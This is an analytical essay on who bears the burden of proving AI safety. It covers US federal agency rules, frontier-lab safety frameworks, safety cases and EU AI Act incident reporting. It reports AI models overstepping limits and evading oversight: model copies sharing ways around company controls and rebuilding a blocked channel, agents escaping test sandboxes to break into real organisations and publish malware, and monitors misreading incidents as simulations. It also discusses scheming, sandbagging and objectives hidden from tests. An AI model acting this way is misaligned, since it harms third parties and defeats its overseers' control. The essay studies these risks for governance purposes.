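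The test is sensible, but it is hard to meet while saving much time, because the case that a human made the decision gets weaker as the AI saves more work. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and reading an application takes ten minutes. An official who reads them all needs about 167 hours, with or without the AI's scores. An official who reads only the 50 with the highest scores needs about eight hours, but the AI has effectively rejected the other 950.

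Agencies may not have the staff for careful review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, as saying that his department no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop. Where that is true, a rebuttal based on human review relies on review that doesn't happen.

OPM worried about the opposite mistake. Its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* complained that agencies were interpreting the high-impact standard too cautiously, while hiring took 87 days on average. Some agencies probably did refuse useful tools. But a high-impact label doesn't prohibit a tool, as OPM's own memo points out, so an agency that wants to use one can do the tests.

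### Testing someone else's model

An agency that accepts the burden of proof often has to show that a system it didn't build is safe. According to Brookings, contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies disclosed the developer. OMB requires an agency without access to the code, model or data to test the system from outside, either by querying it and checking its answers or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.

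An agency can gather a lot of evidence by querying the system. ICE could have run old applications through its screener and compared the scores with how those recruits turned out. It could also have swapped only the names on résumés to see whether the scores changed. If none of 3,000 such swaps changed a score, the 3/n rule would put the rate of name-driven changes below one in 1,000 for similar résumés.

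A test run by the vendor is weaker evidence, because the vendor could run it several times or train the system on the test data. OMB advises agencies to make sure vendors don't train on the test data, but an agency can do little more than ask if it has no access to the training process.

Agencies need some evidence that only the developer has. The impact assessment must summarise the data used to train the AI and explain why that data suits the AI's purpose. OpenAI has disclosed little about GPT-4's training data, so ICE could hardly have completed that part without OpenAI's help. An agency also can't see failures that other customers have reported, and it may not notice when a developer updates the model and makes earlier tests obsolete. A deployer can therefore show on its own how well a system does a particular job, but it can't provide everything the memo requires.

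One remedy is for agencies to demand the evidence before signing the contract. M-25-21 encourages them to record a product's known limitations and the sources of its training data, and to consider contract terms on monitoring and evaluation. These recommendations don't entitle an agency to anything the vendor hasn't agreed to provide. The memo also recommends barring vendors from training their commercial products on government data without permission. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describes a companion memo, M-25-22, on how agencies should buy AI.

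In December 2025 OMB went further for large language models by telling agencies to obtain basic documents such as a model card, which summarises how the developer built and tested the model. A model card is useful, but it contains much less information than the raw test results and covers the underlying model rather than the agent a contractor has built on it. There are no public figures on how many contracts give agencies more than these basic documents.

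The burden of proof should in principle give an agency more leverage in these negotiations, since it would have to shut down a system it couldn't document. The threat of a shutdown is weaker if both sides know the agency can relabel the system instead.

### Agents that do many jobs

M-25-21 covers fully autonomous systems, but it regulates each use of AI separately. This suits a résumé screener, which has one use. An agent, though, might both draft letters and sort benefit claims, and only the sorting would be presumed high-impact.

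The memo is clearest about agents that act with no human review. The agency can't credit the decision to an official's judgment, so the agent's output must be the principal basis for the agency's action. Whether the agency must test the agent then depends on whether the action affects anyone's rights or safety. If a federal agency used the purchasing agent to pay ordinary invoices, it probably wouldn't have to test it under this memo, even though taxpayers would lose money on every forged invoice it paid. If the same agent decided who gets benefits, the presumption would apply.

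Agents that prepare information for people are harder to classify. HHS uses an agentic Palantir system to read notices about children whom border officials have separated from their parents, and to extract details about the parents. In 2024, HHS flagged the system as affecting safety, but it has since rebutted the presumption on the grounds that the system only extracts data. But if the system misses a detail, staff might never follow up, and the child's family would have no decision to appeal.

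OMB requires a new assessment after a significant change in a system's purpose or scope, but an agent's job can also change without anyone noticing or reporting it. At the April deadline, the Energy Department removed the high-impact label from Copilot Studio at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Staff can use Copilot Studio to build their own agents, so its risks depend on what they build. More than three-quarters of the largest agencies have given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report some widely used commercial AI in consolidated form.

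Rojas would let agents work without a person watching only if they had minimal privileges and ran on networks that the department continuously monitors. This is compatible with M-25-21, which requires oversight suited to the use rather than human approval of every action. Rojas's conditions also suggest a practical way to define an agent's use. An agency could assess the agent for a fixed list of accounts and tools, and treat any addition as a significant change that needs a new assessment.

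## How AI companies act when a danger has not been ruled out

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have written rules for themselves that resemble the ones OMB gives federal agencies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months (Anthropic, 2026). Each company picks dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests new models and promises stronger safeguards for any that reach a threshold.

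### Safeguards unless tests rule out the danger

Many test results are neither clearly above a threshold nor clearly below it. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to strengthen its protections unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold, which works like a rebuttable presumption of danger.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets requirements according to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. It bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model with a "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A group of OpenAI's own leaders advises on which safeguards are enough. Like a federal agency under M-25-21, each company produces the evidence and then judges it.

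When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed stronger protections against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it applied them anyway. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. Filters checked conversations for a narrow class of dangerous content, and more than 100 security controls protected the model from theft. Anthropic didn't try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, and it kept the right to remove the protections if later tests showed the model didn't need them.

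OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both products went on sale on schedule because the missing evidence led to added safeguards rather than a decision to withhold release.

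Some arithmetic shows why safeguards don't need much evidence of danger. Suppose they cost C and would prevent a share r of the loss L that a dangerous model would cause. They are worth adding when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds

C / (r × L).

Suppose safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent 90% of a $10 billion loss if the model is dangerous. Counting everyone's losses, a company should add them if the chance of danger is above about 0.6%. But if only $100 million of the loss would fall on the company itself, the safeguards are worth their cost to the company only if that chance is above 56%. A company that writes its own rules therefore has a reason to demand much stronger evidence of danger than the public would want.

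### What the companies changed

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. It reduced the capability levels to two, High and Critical, and moved the risk of AI-driven persuasion from the framework to other policies. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company hadn't yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

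Anthropic's early changes, which it lists on its policy page, were small. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late and finding that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders.

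The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more powerful models if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy included that commitment and tied each capability level to required protections. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead publishes safety goals, which it calls nonbinding and grades itself on, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

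Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, politicians had become less interested in regulation. Third, the protections it expected to need next might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition".

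Anthropic kept the burden of production described in section one, and even added to it, but gave up the default that enforced it. The old policy required Anthropic to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards, while the new one requires it to describe the gap in a report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic's reasons explain why it might achieve little by stopping alone. They are less convincing as a reason for the company to be surprised, since it wrote the original policy for the case where a dangerous capability arrives before the means of controlling it.

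In a later version of its policy, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It also restored a little outside pressure by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request external reviews of the risk reports. Google DeepMind made smaller changes. It added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added another type of capability level in some domains.

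That August, OpenAI faced a harder test of its framework than ChatGPT agent had been. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model, meaning that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

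Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed more pauses. The company had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring was using roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI had treated missing evidence as a sign of danger for 25 days, and the later evidence supported that choice.

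The framework only partly explains why OpenAI tightened security, because the company would have done so anyway after its agents broke into another company's systems that summer. It is also somewhat unclear who applies the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, though OpenAI says the team still exists. The company has promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how it contains and monitors models at each stage.

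### Safety cases and affirmative safety

A threshold test checks whether a model can do something dangerous, while a safety case must explain why the system is safe enough to use. A safety case consists of an objective, an argument, supporting evidence, and a scope. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the argument as the bridge between the evidence and the claim it supports.

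For the purchasing agent, the objective might be fewer than one wrong payment per 1,000 invoices. The scope could be one version of the agent, paying known suppliers up to $500 at a time. The evidence might be 3,000 correct payments and a test in which hired fraudsters tried to fool the agent. The argument would have to show that future invoices will resemble those in the trial, that the hired fraudsters were as skilled as real ones, and that nobody can change a supplier's bank details without a clerk noticing. Most disputes would be about the argument, because both sides can check the payment records.

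Lee and colleagues note that traditional safety cases rely on fixed specifications and predictable parts, but developers learn what an AI model can do only after training it. A safety case for the purchasing agent would also need a plan for updates, like the change plans the FDA approves for medical devices.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators list the risks of high-risk AI and set an acceptable level for each, and that developers be required to show that they stay below it. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for large-scale misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. The proposal follows the example of nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

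The proposal settles the acceptable level of risk and who judges the evidence, both of which company frameworks leave to the company. But its example limits don't specify a time period, and 1 in 100,000 per year is a very different standard from 1 in 100,000 per model. Testing can't establish such a figure directly. By the 3/n rule, it would take 300,000 trials without a catastrophe, and nobody can run even one realistic trial of losing control of an AI system. Developers would have to combine evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training with evidence about their own security and emergency plans. Nuclear engineers combine failure rates for pumps and valves in a similar way, but they have decades of data on those parts.

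### DeepMind's case that its model couldn't scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit safety cases for a frontier model. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. This argument doesn't require proof that the model has good goals, because a model that can't scheme successfully doesn't pose this danger, whatever its goals are.

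DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need basic situational awareness, which means understanding its own circumstances well enough to act on them. It would also need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops anyone less stealthy. DeepMind tested Gemini on tasks meant to measure both abilities, found that it did poorly, and concluded that it lacked at least one of them.

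Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) praises the case's clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. Its first criticism is that the case's objective and scope were unclear. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. The case covered "internal deployment", but they couldn't tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything.

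The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both events were accidents that involved no stealth, whereas DeepMind's case concerns deliberate sabotage. But if a harmful change can get past ordinary checks by accident, a model with the same access could presumably get one past them on purpose, so the CrowdStrike example is a serious problem for the first step of DeepMind's case.

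To weigh the test results, Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely they would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false, the same comparison that separated the two tests in the purchasing example. They gave verbal ratings and no numbers, because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been largely guesswork:

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
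|---|---|
| It isn't reliably as stealthy as top humans on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It isn't that stealthy in real use | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably show the kinds of situational awareness that DeepMind tested | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in real use | Weak |

The safety case depends on the claims about real use. The evidence for them is weak, partly because a deployed model may have tools and accumulated context that it lacked in the tests, and partly because DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

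None of this shows that Gemini was dangerous. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which may have answers it didn't publish, and they judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although it may only have been research. They also blame the state of the field more than the company. Still, a single round of review took four person-months, and Google had released newer models before the review was published. DeepMind is also trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence the safety case relies on, since a model that understands its situation is more useful. A safety case based on inability therefore has to specify which new results would invalidate it.

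### Can anyone meet the burden?

Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that tests of behaviour can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals its objective whenever someone is testing it produces the same results as a model without one. Governments nevertheless increasingly ask for evidence on questions like this. Looking inside the model could help, but Seth and Sankarapu concede that the methods aren't mature enough, and outside testers rarely have the access to use them.

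Suppose 100 of 1,000 purchasing agents have a hidden objective, and 50 of those conceal it perfectly under test. Unlimited testing would expose the other 50, leaving 950 agents that pass, 50 of them unsafe. The risk that an agent is unsafe would fall from 10% before testing to 5.3% for an agent that passes. That is still above the company's 5% threshold, and more testing of the same kind could not lower it further.

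| Evidence | Agents not ruled out | Chance of a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% |
| Endless tests of behaviour | 950 | 5.3% |
| The same, plus a detector that reads the agent's internal activity | About 894 | 0.3% |

The last row assumes a detector that catches 95% of the concealing agents and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. Seth and Sankarapu report experiments in which detectors did at least this well at separating deceptive answers from honest ones. But researchers build such detectors from examples they already know to be deceptive. Nobody knows whether the detectors would work as well on an objective a model picked up by accident in training, so the 0.3% is not a reliable estimate.

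Commenters on AI safety forums argue that a law requiring developers to prove safety beyond a reasonable doubt would ban AI development, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like. If officials didn't enforce the law literally, they worry, developers might comply by submitting a 6,000-page filing that only large companies could afford, or by proving something trivial, such as that a model never prints a slur. Many of the European chemical dossiers lacked required data, which suggests that the worry about paperwork is realistic.

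One reply is that a burden of proof needn't demand certainty. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, accepts that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe. Clinical trials can't cover every patient either, but their structure has made claims about medicines more reliable. Navaie wants stronger evidence where failures would be worse or harder to reverse. This approach deals well with the problem that testers can't try every input. It deals less well with the possibility that a system will conceal unsafe behavior during tests, which drug trials don't face.

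A safety standard could also compare an AI agent with whatever does the same work now. Lee and colleagues observe that people often judge AI against existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. Like an AI agent, a clerk who pays invoices might have a hidden objective, such as a plan to embezzle, that no interview can rule out. Companies employ clerks anyway and rely on spending limits and audits. But Barrett and colleagues point out that AI systems act faster than people and can all fail in the same way at once, whereas a large number of clerks are unlikely to start embezzling at the same time. Comparing each model only with its predecessor is riskier still. If every release is 10% more dangerous than the last, each one looks nearly as safe as the one before, but the danger more than doubles after eight releases.

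Limiting what the agent may do is often the most practical answer. With a cap on payments and a clerk approving large ones, the company's threshold was about 14%, so a 5.3% risk of a hidden objective would be acceptable. The cap has to be set where the agent can't change it, such as at the bank. It is then enough to prove that the agent couldn't do much damage if it had a hidden objective, without proving that it has none. That is much easier to prove for an agent that pays invoices than for one that writes a company's security software.

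For some systems, a burden that nobody can meet may be the right one. If a failure would do a million times as much harm as the system does good, the risk of failure has to be below about one in a million, and no developer can show that when half of the dangerous systems could pass every available test. The rule then amounts to a ban, but that isn't an argument against it, because the ban follows from the stakes and from how little anyone knows. Seth and Sankarapu's objection applies only to such high-stakes claims, and they think behavioural tests are often good enough for moderate ones. Anthropic made the better argument against refusing when it dropped its pause commitment. If one developer stops and its rivals don't, the public may face much the same risk, so a burden this heavy probably has to apply to every developer at once.

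### Who checks the company's judgment

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models under terms the developer set. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post it published (METR, 2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests also come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

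In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions.

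METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which is one of the dangers Anthropic's thresholds cover. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

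That right is valuable because it lets METR's readers know that withheld evidence exists and that an independent group has seen it. Readers of a normal company report can't tell whether anything has been withheld. METR's readers still can't tell what the evidence shows, since a company protecting trade secrets would withhold reassuring evidence as well as alarming evidence. METR itself found that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but nobody else can check the reasoning.

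OpenAI's programme is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research explains that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

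NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found these terms much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge but welcomes it as a credible, voluntary start. Because the scope is fixed, a report from Transluce of no problem with OpenAI's tests for deception would be some evidence about those tests, but none about training runs that Transluce's staff never saw.

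## Agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and the European duty to report

Companies test AI agents before release partly to prevent dangerous ones from hurting anybody. In 2026 some of these tests caused harm themselves, because the agents broke into the computer systems of uninvolved organisations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers models still being tested.

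### The break-ins

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI disclosed its models' role five days later. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an isolated environment, and the models had escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about.

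OpenAI had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, summarises a talk in which two OpenAI employees explained that copies of the models had been sharing ways around the company's controls. OpenAI's monitoring missed this for roughly two months, until an unrelated outage exposed it. The company shut down the channel the copies were using, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the attack followed.

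OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on July 23 and had found three break-ins by the next day. On July 27 Anthropic told two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, but it couldn't reach the third. It published its account on July 30.

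In each test, Anthropic asked a Claude model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database of real records. Another put malicious software on a public registry. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had run the software, and the model used the information this gave it to enter a security company's systems. The third broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

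In August, Anthropic found a batch of tests that its first search had missed, including a fourth break-in from January. It disclosed this on September 9, after searching about 481 million records and finding no other case as serious. The wider search found the four known cases again, which suggests that it worked. But Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million records that an initial filter had flagged. Anthropic also reported that some of its new monitors would have missed the worst of the four incidents, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the incident as a simulation.

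By September, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had both assumed that the tests were offline, and nobody had to show this before running them. Checking whether a machine can reach the internet is much easier than checking whether an agent is safe, and Anthropic accepts that more careful checks would have helped. A rule that no test could start until someone had confirmed it was offline would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. It wouldn't have been enough for OpenAI, whose models got out of an environment that really was isolated, so a test of a capable hacking agent also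 needs someone watching it.

Three other incidents involved OpenAI's agents. In the spring, they spent two months posting about 18,000 messages to each other on a disused German-language wiki. In May, they flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses the last two.

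| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who made it public first | Did the developer tell the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three | From April | July 24 | Anthropic, July 30 | Yes, before publication |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | Anthropic, September 9 | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | Unclear | Hugging Face, July 16 | Yes, before OpenAI's announcement |
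| OpenAI and the German wiki | Spring | Weeks before September 5 | Outside researchers | Yes, on an undisclosed date |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | May | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI and the Australian portal | June | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI hasn't said |

### Withholding or confusion?

A company withholds strategically if it knows about an incident and keeps quiet because disclosure would hurt it. Anthropic's first three cases show little sign of this. The company published them six days after finding them, when two of the victims had noticed nothing. But it failed to look earlier, and the January break-in had been in its records for about seven months. These dates come from Anthropic, though it has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

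Anthropic's first explanation was also too favorable to its models. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. By September, further experiments had convinced it that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were using the real internet. Anthropic says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and that it did so because it was hurrying to disclose. A regulator that wants prompt reports should therefore expect the first version to be partly wrong and require a second one.

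The German wiki incident is the best evidence of strategic withholding. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it on September 5. The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, so OpenAI could reasonably have doubted that the law required a report. That doubt might explain not filing a report with the EU, but it is a poor explanation for saying nothing publicly until outsiders had found the messages.

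The RubyGems case is harder to judge. LawAI suggests that OpenAI may not have reported it partly because the rules are unclear. The timing may also have mattered, because in May the reporting duty already applied but the EU couldn't yet enforce it. Silence fits both explanations, since a company that wants to stay quiet will also prefer the narrowest reading of an unclear rule. A clearer rule would make it easier to tell which companies had been confused.

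### What the AI Act requires

The Act's most detailed requirements are for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Before selling one, the developer must document how it built and tested the system and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. This puts the burden of production on the developer before sale, as drug law does. But in most cases the developer does the assessment itself. The purchasing agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because paying invoices isn't on the Act's list.

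These rules were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. From December 2, 2027, certain deployers must also assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

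A second set of rules covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can try to rebut this. Under Article 55, the developer must assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, secure the model against theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

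The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others have signed. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Reporting an incident doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing.

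Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for the first year the office could only engage with companies informally. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. A breach of the Act can also help an injured person in court, through the product liability presumptions.

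A general-purpose model, unlike a new medicine, can go on sale without approval. Even if the developer's evidence is poor, the model stays available until the Commission acts. The Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that fines are the most the AI Office can really impose. The unit that enforces the rules had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

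### Does a break-in during a test count?

Whether a company had to report one of these break-ins depends on whether the incident was "serious" and whether the Act applied to the model at the time, both of which are in dispute.

The Act defines an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI points out that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Of the four, the attack on Hugging Face plausibly fits only harm to property, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects. If so, an agent could copy a company's entire customer database without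 causing a serious incident.

The Commission tried to fix this in its guidelines, which, like the code of practice, treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. LawAI argues that the guidelines cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because they mention a model copying itself out of a secure environment. This reading is sensible, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. The reading also would not clearly cover the wiki, where agents behaved in ways nobody intended but did no measurable damage.

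An agent's escape can give regulators a useful warning even if it does no harm, but a definition based on harm leaves it out. LawAI wants companies to also report near misses that show a model is materially more dangerous than people thought.

The other dispute is about the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the test was internal and the main model was unreleased. LawAI disagrees. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face. Since a model's involvement can be indirect, LawAI argues that Sol brought the whole incident within the Act, including what the unreleased model did.

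This argument wouldn't help with an incident that involved only unreleased models. The break-ins by Anthropic's agents all happened in tests that the company normally runs before release, so it could have claimed the exemption, but it informed the Commission anyway. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that accidentally reaches the open internet has arguably become a real-world test.

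The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this doesn't give companies enough legal certainty. He also thinks legislators would need to update the Act if the exemption turned out to be broad.

Küsters's point about timing is the strongest argument for closing the gap. Companies run their most demanding tests before release, often with safeguards off, so an exemption for that period excludes some of the times when a model is most dangerous. Other safety rules apply before a product goes on sale. The FDA can stop a human trial of an unapproved drug, and Küsters notes that independent aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

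### What the Commission has asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of the most capable models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also opened a channel for whistleblowers. More than 30 companies received requests, so they were not limited to companies that had disclosed break-ins.

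The AI Office later looked more closely at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were getting harder to monitor.

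On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the research exemption by treating the break-ins as evidence that the companies had failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

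### The cost of going first

In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo quotes a Commission official who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported their July incidents privately before going public. They are now the two companies facing investigation. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to report incidents, or not to look for them.

This isn't entirely fair to the Commission, which can hardly ignore a break-in just because the company responsible was honest about it, and an investigation isn't a punishment. But Anthropic found its own incidents and told victims who hadn't noticed, while outsiders exposed the Hugging Face attack and the wiki before OpenAI said anything publicly. If both companies end up with similar fines, other developers will learn that finding and reporting an incident early doesn't help them.

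Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its old tests include a break-in it doesn't know about. Searching the records would cost €0.5 million. Reporting a break-in would cost €10 million in legal work, fines and lost business. An unreported one would cost €40 million if outsiders discovered it, but there is only a 10% chance that they would. The table shows the developer's average cost, in millions of euros, as regulators add one measure after another:

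| Rule | Search and report | Search and hide | Don't search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Hiding a known break-in costs €200 million if discovered | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Also, a prompt report costs only €3 million | 1.1 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
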